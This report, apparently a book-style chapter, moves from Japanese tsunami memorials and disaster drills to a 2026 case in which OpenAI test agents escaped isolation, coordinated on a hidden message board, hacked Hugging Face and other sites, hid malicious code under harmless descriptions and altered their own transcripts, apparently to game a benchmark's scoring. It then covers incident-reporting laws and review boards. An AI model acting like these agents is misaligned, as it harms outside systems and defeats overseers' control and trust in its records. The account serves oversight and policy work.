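目時 thinks other factors besides the stone helped keep houses off the lower ground. The hamlet was small, it had lost everything twice, and people had new homes to move to. They also used the land below for fishing huts around the harbor and later a campsite. In 1982, the fiftieth anniversary of the 1933 disaster by Japanese reckoning, local people put up a statue there of Kannon, the Buddhist figure of compassion, in memory of the dead. Using the lower ground for work and mourning made people less likely to build houses on it.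 The 2011 tsunami carried away all of the statue except its head.

Yoshihama, farther south, moved uphill after the 1896 tsunami and is sometimes called a miracle village. According to the Pulitzer Center (2018), it had one death in 2011. Survivors of the 1933 tsunami had carved a memorial on a boulder that the wave threw ashore, but road builders later buried it, and it stayed hidden until the 2011 tsunami tore the road away. The village kept its houses on high ground even while the stone was buried. The mayor who led the move, Ushitaro Kashiwazaki, had lost much of his family in 1896. The villagers turned the old site into rice fields, so the land still gave them an income. At Bon, 30 to 40 households still visit the home of Kashiwazaki's descendants, where a scroll shows the relatives who died.

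Reporters went to Aneyoshi because people there had obeyed the stone and a tsunami then came. Many other stones carry similar instructions. Those at Fudai, for example, tell people not to build below the lots that the prefecture had approved. Visitors don't come to see stones that people ignored, or stones that people obeyed on slopes no later tsunami reached. A resident of Massaki, a district of Ofunato with unusually many markers, told 目時 it was a pity that people had built on the seaward side of such a good one and suffered for it. Anyone judging what the stones achieve would have to count cases like that too.

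### A song on Simeulue

Oral tradition can also preserve a warning after the witnesses have died. A tsunami killed many people on the Indonesian island of Simeulue in 1907. Islanders called it *smong* and used stories and songs to teach later generations to run to the hills if the ground shook hard and the sea drew back. On December 26, 2004, the Indian Ocean tsunami reached parts of the island within about ten minutes of the earthquake, too soon for any official warning. Seven of roughly 78,000 islanders died. Brian McAdoo and colleagues (2006), who interviewed survivors, credited the oral tradition with saving thousands of lives.

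This was 97 years after the event, so living witnesses cannot explain it. Simeulue had other advantages, since hills stand close behind many of its villages and the earthquake was too strong to miss. It is also only one island, and is famous for the same reason as Aneyoshi. But the tradition is much easier to follow than a flood's lesson about where to found a village. Running uphill after a strong earthquake takes a few hours, whereas living away from the river is inconvenient every day. Each tremor also gives parents a reason to retell the story.

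### Surveys after the 2011 tsunami

A fair test of whether the stones reduced deaths in 2011 would compare death rates in places with and without them that flooded to similar depths. Ignoring depth would make the comparison misleading, because people put up stones where earlier tsunamis had done the most harm, and those places may flood deeply again. Ushiyama, Honma and colleagues (2014), in *Relationship between Primary Causes and Rate of Victim*, mapped 5,485 deaths along the Sanriku coast in half-kilometer squares and found that the death rate was related to the depth of the water. As late as 2020, researchers at Tohoku University wrote that nobody had shown quantitatively whether handing down the memory of tsunamis reduced deaths.

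In *Tsunami Disaster Tradition before the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake*, Sato and Imamura (2020) asked survivors in two neighboring cities whether and when they had fled. In Rikuzentakata, 357 households replied. People who knew about the 1933 tsunami had 2.6 times the odds of evacuating, and people who often talked about disasters with their families had twice the odds. Neither knowing about a tsunami stone nor taking part in drills predicted evacuation.

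In Kesennuma, where 981 households replied, knowing about past tsunamis made no detectable difference to how soon people left. People left earlier if they felt in danger during the shaking, had expected a tsunami before 2011, or heard an estimate of the wave's height. Fewer people in Kesennuma knew about the old tsunamis, which Sato and Imamura think may explain the difference between the cities. Both surveys questioned only survivors, at least five years after the disaster, so they leave out everyone who stayed and died.

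The null result for stones in Rikuzentakata is weaker evidence against them than it appears. *津波碑の存在認識に関する基礎研究* (Hirakawa, Sato and Imamura, 2017) reports that only 35 percent of respondents there had known about any of the city's 24 stones before 2011, and that most of those who did had no involvement with them. People mainly knew the stones near their homes. 目時 objects that only 31 of the 357 respondents lived in the two districts where several stones stood, and that one item in the regional archive used for the list is a shrine plaque with the relevant words on the back, out of sight.

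目時 therefore surveyed Massaki, where markers should guide people if they do so anywhere. After 1933 the village put up 28 waterline markers, two for each of 14 damaged hamlets, and 18 remain. In July 2022 the survey went to all 1,292 households, and 730 replied. On average they knew of about two of the markers. Only six people, less than 1 percent of those who had lived in the district in 2011, said they had headed for a marker or something similar, while 42 percent had made for high ground. Twenty-eight percent had been outside Massaki when the earthquake struck, so its markers could not have helped them.

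Five percent said that stones or local tradition had made them expect a tsunami, compared with 58 percent who said they knew by instinct. 目時 suggests that years of living among the markers may have shaped that instinct, which is possible but hard to test. Relatives were by far the most common main source of knowledge about the old tsunamis. This agrees with the result for family talk in Rikuzentakata and with Taira Saito's thesis on the 1933 monuments, which stresses the importance of the spoken word alongside the inscriptions. The stones may therefore be most effective when older relatives explain them to children.

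### Anniversaries with a drill

Japan uses the anniversary of the Great Kanto earthquake to practice for disasters. The earthquake, on September 1, 1923, and the fires that followed killed about 105,000 people in and around Tokyo. In 1960, the year after a typhoon killed more than 5,000 people, the cabinet made September 1 Disaster Prevention Day. Ministers rehearse an emergency meeting, and local governments, schools and companies hold drills on or around the date. Nearly everyone who remembered the earthquake has died, but people who know nothing about it can still learn the way to a shelter from the drills.

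Turnout at these drills would show how many people practiced, but not whether they would leave sooner in a real emergency. In surveys in both Rikuzentakata and Kesennuma, taking part in drills did not predict evacuation. These results are inconclusive because the survey question does not distinguish a realistic drill from an hour on a school field, and people in the most dangerous places may be the most likely to attend.

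Two communities in northern Iwate hold their own annual services at memorial stones from the 1933 tsunami. At Yagi, in the town of Hirono, the fire brigade leads a service each March in front of a stone that records 91 local deaths. The service followed an evacuation drill on the same morning until a municipal merger changed the arrangement. The number of residents who attend voluntarily has fallen from 40 or 50 to about ten. At Fudai, officials and residents lay flowers at two stones on March 3, at eight in the morning so that people can come before work. In 2011 nobody died in Hirono, and one person went missing in Fudai. But Fudai also had a large floodgate and a seawall, and 目時 credits the combination of measures, not the services alone.

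High school students in the town of Yamada run a similar event that isn't tied to an anniversary. Since 2023, first-year students have led residents on an annual tour of the town's 14 tsunami stones, explaining what each one records. In 2024, participants on one of the two routes walked uphill from a stone to the current evacuation site and could feel for themselves that the stone's location was not high enough. Ten residents and other visitors came.

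## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a long task on its own. The public had two detailed reports on the break-in within seven weeks, while the NTSB took almost 18 months to explain the missing door plug. But OpenAI wrote one of the reports and controlled the evidence for the other.

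### Warnings before the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but from July 8 they got around both restrictions. They left messages for one another on an internal system and pooled what they found. Between July 11 and 13, they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Most of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

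Other agents had done similar things before. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's technical report on the incident adds that a security alert on June 27 led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using such a board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity disabled the internal system. Responders repaired it, incidentally erasing the agents' messages, and the tests resumed on July 7.

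The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about the message board or its significance, although responders had identified such a board eight days earlier. The warning failed to pass between people in the same company at OpenAI, whereas before the crash of TWA Flight 514 a warning failed to pass from one airline to another.

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company says the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI has since improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident, so this estimate may overstate what the July version would have done.

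### Five days before OpenAI came forward

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

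On July 19, an alert about OpenAI's own systems led its staff to the agents, which had gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. The next day, the two companies compared evidence and realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026). The disclosure left out the earlier warnings, and the public learned that the activity had begun in May only when OpenAI staff spoke at the Black Hat security conference in August (Fortune, 2026).

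### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the agents' behavior. The two sides agreed on terms on July 29. Two METR employees and a researcher from another AI safety group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

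The agreement limited METR to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and to events between June 26 and July 13. Those dates excluded the warnings in May and the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's research cluster. METR also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the alerts, or how training had produced the behavior. It spoke in some depth with nine researchers. It could request data but not search OpenAI's systems itself, and it could not run experiments on the main model, which OpenAI had locked away.

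METR worked from a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of transcripts. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons through a problem.

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 percent of the activity. It then ran a simple search for any agent that had used the message board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 99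 to an agent.

The investigators could now work out which agents had written and read each message. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so METR estimated the times from moments when an agent looked up the date or received a dated reply from a website.

### What METR found

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but this rarely stopped them. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that alerted one.

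METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers. Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve as intended. The agents had quickly found a shortcut to the right answers, but they had read a paper about the test and expected a checker to reject answers found that way. OpenAI's version had no such checker, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

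OpenAI's summary, published the same day, gives a slightly different explanation. It calls agents looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, but also describes the agents' concern with the scoring. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them. Both reports list impossible tasks as a cause. According to OpenAI, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

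### What METR could not establish

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

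Some of the agents had also falsified the evidence by altering the record of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. NTSB investigators do not face this problem, because airplanes do not alter their own flight recorders. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but more skillful tampering might have left no trace.

METR also could not explain why many agents, including all the main coordinators it had identified, stopped running at about the same time early on July 12. They stopped before handing in their work, so nobody knows whether they would have managed to cheat as planned.

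### Comparison with an air accident docket

The NTSB also relies on help from the companies it investigates, but it controls what those companies may release. In the OpenAI investigation, the company decided what the investigators could publish.

| | NTSB, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 | METR, Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope | NTSB | OpenAI and METR, by agreement |
| How investigators got evidence | Cooperation, backed by subpoenas | Requests to OpenAI |
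| What the public can see | A docket of interviews, tests and factual reports | Excerpts in METR's report |
| Who could withhold material | NTSB | OpenAI |
| What happens to recommendations | NTSB tracks each one publicly | METR had no mandate to make or track any |

METR could describe the scope and terms of its work in outline, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and METR had to paraphrase the others it used. According to the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. This is more assurance than readers of a redacted report usually get, but they cannot check it without the transcripts.

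METR submitted its first draft on August 1 and published on August 26, after four rounds of comments from OpenAI. The delay improved the report, because OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them the fuller set of transcripts. METR considers this a strong precedent. It also concedes that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

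OpenAI drew up its own list of improvements. It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in every test where a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These measures address the mistakes of June and July, but OpenAI did not number them or publicly track their status the way the NTSB does with its recommendations. In August it was still reviewing why the early warnings had not led to action.

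Two public archives preserve accounts of the incident. The AI Incident Database lists it as number 1604 and collects a dozen reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that publishes AI-written summaries. Its July 21 summary, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), states that no customer data was stolen, but METR later reported that many agents had downloaded private datasets from Hugging Face. A library that records an incident in its first week must update the entry as investigators learn more.

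### How other cases became known

Hugging Face had a security team that could catch the agents. In September, outside researchers discovered another case and reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

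OpenAI had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". This is a poor reason to leave a case out of a safety record, since people can learn that a problem is common only if somebody records the repetitions. Fortune (2026) then reported that agents had reached a dozen more websites. At Vanderbilt University, public web statistics showed that they had requested one news page tens of thousands of times.

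OpenAI promised rules for disclosing such cases. On September 16 it disclosed six cases, the first under its new framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). It also introduced a process for reporting safety issues inside the company, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Four more cases in October brought the total to 19, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the four as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

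The total, like a count of pilots' voluntary reports, does not measure how often OpenAI's agents misbehave. After July, OpenAI searched the records of millions of earlier runs with better monitoring, so the cases may be concentrated in May and June partly because of where it looked.

In the Australian case, an agent accessed public and restricted files in June that were connected with a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The government learned of this from OpenAI only on September 10. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate data and file names but no patient records (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*).

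Later that month the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. He also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the delay. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the agent may have compromised three other government systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that reveal delays in Canberra, so OpenAI may not have been the only cause of the delay.

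A company can be slow to disclose an incident because it has not noticed it or because it has chosen to keep quiet. A reporting deadline helps only in the second case. Better monitoring would help companies notice incidents sooner, and outsiders already on site might also help.

### Assessors inside the companies

According to The Decoder, METR called on AI companies in late July to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. In October OpenAI's competitor Anthropic went further and gave outsiders access without waiting for an incident. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR employees had access much like that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

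In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

People who already know a company's records should discover sooner that a set of transcripts is incomplete. They might also hear about a warning like the one in May before anything worse happens, if their agreed scope covers it. Because METR has people at both companies, it could notice one company repeating the other's mistake, although confidentiality may limit what it can say.

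Anthropic compared its METR visitors to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But banks can't turn examiners away, and Anthropic and OpenAI chose to invite their assessors. An assessor who wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, as METR acknowledged in August. The assessors also can't order a company to stop a test, a power that the Navy's submarine program gives to people outside the project.

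### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

If the case depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen, the company's own record of near-misses may count against it. The state can cite OpenAI's admissions that a team saw the message board in May and that early signals should have led it to respond sooner. The law that keeps NTSB reports out of damages suits does not cover reports by OpenAI or METR. Other AI companies may respond by writing less down or having lawyers direct their investigations. OpenAI reported that it retained outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. Companies often use this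 arrangement to claim legal privilege over the experts' findings.

Secrecy has risks too. Outsiders found the posts on the German wiki, and OpenAI then had to explain why it had said nothing. A company without records of its near-misses would also struggle to show it had taken them seriously.

The lawsuit could also add to the public record. METR could only ask for data, but a court can order OpenAI to produce documents and make its staff testify under oath, including about the warnings that METR's agreement excluded. An early settlement might keep that evidence private. Litigation can make a company less willing to revise its account of an accident, as may have happened with Union Carbide's sabotage theory. OpenAI made its most damaging admissions in August, before California sued, so they do not show how candid it will be now. Its next report on a serious incident will be better evidence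 of that, especially if it again lists the warnings that staff missed.

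## Laws and proposed boards for AI incidents

METR could investigate the break-in at Hugging Face only because OpenAI invited it. No American agency was responsible for finding out why an AI system had failed, although from 2022 to early 2025 the United States had a board that investigated cyberattacks. California now requires AI companies to report some serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027. Since June 2026, members of Congress have proposed wider reporting rules and a new investigation board.

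### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In December 2020 Americans learned that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds. President Biden issued a cybersecurity order five months later. According to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*, the order called for review boards modeled on the NTSB. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, with members from federal agencies and private companies. Biden had told it to begin with SolarWinds, but its first review dealt with a flaw in Log4j, widely used free software.

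The board's best-known review covered a 2023 breach in which hackers backed by the Chinese state broke into Microsoft's cloud systems and read US officials' email. The State Department noticed because it paid Microsoft for more detailed logs than most customers had. That September Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key they used. It later failed to find the file this explanation depended on, but corrected the account only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) reports that the board blamed "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors". Microsoft accepted responsibility and said it was working on all 16 of the board's recommendations.

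Microsoft cooperated, but the board had no subpoena power and could not have forced it to. Egan and Nie add that the board was short of resources and its members served part-time. Some kept jobs at technology companies, which gave the board expertise but also possible conflicts of interest. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a hearing on the board's achievements and the remaining questions.

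DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have required the department to maintain the board, but Congress did not pass it. The Trump administration was therefore able to dissolve the board in early 2025 without asking Congress, which has refused all of the president's requests to close the Chemical Safety Board. The cyber board was reviewing Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies at the time and never published that review. Its dissolution also left nobody to ask Microsoft whether it had carried out the 16 recommendations.

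Australia created its Cyber Incident Review Board by statute in 2024. Egan and Nie say that it was inspired by the American board and does not assign fault. Unlike the American board, it can require companies to hand over documents if they refuse a request. It publishes its findings but can put sensitive material in a separate, protected report. Its weakness is that a government minister must approve each review's terms of reference and could use that power to narrow a review of the government's own mistakes, such as the delays in Canberra after an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal.

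### What AI companies must report

Three AI laws contain reporting duties, though some do not yet apply. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which it classifies as posing systemic risk, and for "high-risk" systems used in areas such as hiring.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Do near-misses count? | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
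| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Only some cases of deception by a model | Anonymized yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Broadly as in California | Yearly report |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | No | No duty to publish reports |
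| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | National authorities | 15 days, or less for deaths and damage to critical infrastructure | No | No duty to publish reports |

California law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. This requires no harm, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

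Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, but the agents got around OpenAI's controls, so California law probably required a report only if they had deceived the company and this had made a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that these conditions were not met, especially in May, when a team first saw an agent using an improvised message board. The law is therefore least likely to require reports of the events that would give the earliest warning.

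The European definition of a serious incident also requires harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for companies to include data on near-misses when these seem connected to a serious incident. Investigators would find this data useful, but they would receive it only after the accident.

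The public will learn even less, since a yearly total might show that companies lost control of three models, but not what another company should change. NASA's aviation system publishes the accounts with names removed. Hiding a company's identity is harder with AI because so few companies build the most advanced models that a detailed description may reveal which one is involved. Even if readers can guess the company, they still learn more from the account than from the total.

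### Three reporting bills

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, an early advocate of NTSB-style boards for cybersecurity, introduced an AI bill on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. Under the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would collect voluntary reports from companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics. The bill defines an incident as any event that materially increases the risk of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment, so near-misses would count.

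NIST would give all reports of the same event one identifying number, record the causes and publish anonymized descriptions in a database. It would have to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident, which could catch errors but would also give the company a chance to argue for softer wording. Warner's bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, which would design tests for models and recommend good practice but would not investigate incidents. The House Science Committee's summary of *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a similar voluntary program and national database.

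The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers to tell the Secretary of Commerce within seven days if a model tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get unauthorized access or resist shutdown. Developers would also have to report the theft of model weights and the discovery of certain dangerous capabilities. The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for each day of a violation.

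An unusual clause in Moran's bill would require a company to report a near-miss if the event was reasonably likely to happen, would have posed a serious risk, and was prevented only by luck or some other circumstance outside the company's own safeguards. The clause would not apply if the safeguards worked. This keeps the number of reports down, but it leaves out cases in which the last of several safeguards worked after the others had failed.

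The agents' message board in May might have been reportable anyway, as an attempt to get around safeguards. The bill exempts behavior that appears solely because a test was designed to elicit it, but only if the model is not in production use and the behavior does not suggest that it would act the same way in production. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so the exemption might not have covered evasion of OpenAI's own restrictions. If the duty had applied, the government would have had a report by early June, about five weeks before the break-in, though someone in the Commerce Department would still have had to recognize its importance.

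Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It uses California's four kinds of incident but drops the requirement of death or injury for stolen weights and loss of control, so three of the four require no harm, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. The break-in at Hugging Face could well have qualified as a loss of control, though the bill does not define that phrase.

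The reports would be confidential, but Congress and the president would receive an anonymized summary each year from 2028. Every three months, large developers would also send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. State attorneys general could request incident reports and sue companies that failed to file them.

### Proposals for a new board

Egan and Nie proposed an AI Security Review Board in February 2026, before the summer's incidents. They wanted it to have full-time members, dedicated funding and subpoena power, all of which the cyber board had lacked. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced a similar plan in September. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes his proposed Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members to five-year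 terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to one party.

Johnson reports that Markey's board could subpoena witnesses and employ its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would review near-misses and gaps in federal regulation as well as attacks, and would not assign legal fault. The board would closely resemble the NTSB, but its reviews would concern attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face might qualify because the government lists information technology as a critical infrastructure sector, but the German wiki where OpenAI's agents left thousands of posts almost certainly would not.

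The appointment process is another weakness. The Chemical Safety Board has the same five-seat design, and empty seats once left it with a single member and a backlog of unfinished reports. Congress could reduce this risk by letting members stay until their successors arrive, or by allowing senior staff to publish factual findings without a vote.

A bipartisan bill to create a cyber and AI review board followed in November. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links it to that month's series of technology outages and reports that lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for AI agents in federal agencies. Bipartisan support may matter more than the bill's details, because any bill not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress.

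The reporting bills had made little progress by late summer. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that Moran's bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25, and PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026) shows that Warner's went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Warner's bill still had no co-sponsors in August, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026).

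Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in the new year (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and write new rules (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*), while Republicans complain that the government does not enforce the laws it has. Sponsors of this year's bills will have to introduce them again.

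### Libraries built from the news

Until governments publish more, the main public records of AI failures come from the press. The AI Incident Database opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a link to a published report. Editors decide whether to include it, and they group reports of the same event under one number. They accept near-misses as well as harm. The OECD's monitor began in 2023 and uses software to scan news articles from around the world. It separates incidents from "hazards", which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

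An AI company cannot delay or veto an entry in either project, and both can include failures that a company would never report voluntarily. But they can record a near-miss inside a company only if somebody makes it public. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in late May and outsiders heard about it in August, so another company could not have learned about it from either library in June.

Journalists also choose stories for their readers, not for engineers. A news article may report that agents broke into a website without explaining which permission let them reach the internet, so an entry based on it would be of little use to somebody designing a test. Like pilots' voluntary reports, the entries cannot show how often failures happen, because a rise in entries may only mean that more reporters are covering AI.

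### Getting people to report

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, probably at NIST, partly modeled on aviation's confidential reporting systems. Like NASA in aviation, NIST would suit this role because it cannot punish the people who report to it. Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department would both receive the reports and enforce the duty to file them. Under Obernolte's bill, Commerce would receive the reports, but federal and state attorneys general would sue companies for not filing them.

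Most AI proposals rely on companies to report incidents, whereas NASA gets much of its information from individual pilots and controllers. A warning raised inside a company can stay there, as one did at OpenAI before the break-in. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public submit reports, which could include employees, as California's system already does. California also protects some employees from retaliation, but mainly those who manage serious risks, so an engineer who maintains the servers and notices something odd may not be protected.

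Companies need some protection too. Moran's bill would keep reports secret and bar their use as evidence in court against the company that filed them. A victim could still sue using facts obtained independently, as victims of air crashes can. This compromise is reasonable because reporting an incident would not free a company from liability.

Another clause in Moran's bill would bar any government from using the information to regulate the company that supplied it, except to deal with a risk to national security or public safety. The FAA can't use a confidential report to punish a pilot, but it can use what it learns to change a rule. Under the bill, a company might argue in court that a new rule relied on its own report. The exception would cover many such rules, but the argument could still cause long delays. Congress could avoid this by protecting companies from penalties without limiting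 how regulators use what they learn.

Too many reports would also be a problem. OpenAI searched the records of millions of agent runs after July. If a small fraction contain attempts to deceive an operator, a strict seven-day rule could produce thousands of reports that nobody has time to read. The government would then be in the position of the FAA, which had plenty of data on close encounters near Washington but did not act on it. NASA has specialists who screen its reports first. An AI program would need similar staff and a way to group reports of the same behavior.

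### Keeping the evidence

If the underlying records are gone, investigators can use a report only as a starting point. Records can be lost without anyone intending to hide anything. When OpenAI's staff repaired an internal system on July 4, they incidentally erased the agents' messages.

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short, because Egan and Nie cite an average of eight months for organizations to identify and contain a data breach. A company could legally delete its logs before anyone knew they mattered. The Act has a useful rule for incidents that people have noticed. Until the provider has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

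The FRONTIER Act requires developers to keep any text they redact from their published reports for five years and to send the government an unredacted copy. This would help someone check what a company had withheld, but the Act does not require developers to keep the logs of a failed test. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran introduced with the California Democrat Ted Lieu, would require companies to keep forensic records for investigators, including model weights and the data that systems record as they run. The bill would also let the government order a company to shut down a dangerous system, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

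An investigation board could put most of its evidence in a public docket, as the NTSB does, but would have to remove working attack methods, passwords and personal data. It could withhold other material until companies had fixed the flaws. Even a partly public docket would be better than excerpts chosen with the company's approval.

The reporting bills have no equivalent of the NTSB's numbered recommendations and recorded replies. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, since it would make the largest developers hire licensed outside assessors to recommend corrective actions and check whether the company took them. But each assessor would deal with one company at a time. If an assessor told OpenAI that on-call staff must be able to stop a test, nobody would necessarily ask its competitors whether their staff could. A board could send the same recommendation to every developer and publish which ones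 had replied.

### Rerunning a failure

An AI investigator who has the model's weights and a complete log could come close to rerunning an incident with one part changed, which an air investigator cannot do with a crash. The weights allow the investigator to run the same model, and the log supplies the input the model had received up to a given moment, including its instructions, earlier messages and tool outputs.

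Suppose an agent attacks a website halfway through a task. Investigators restore the log up to the step before the attack and run the model from there 100 times inside a sealed copy of its environment, and it attacks in 60 of those runs. They then change one thing, telling the agent that some tasks are impossible and that it may stop, and it attacks in only 10. The drop is strong evidence that pressure to finish an impossible task contributed to the attack. METR could not run this test with the main model at OpenAI and had to infer the agents' motives mostly from what the agents wrote.

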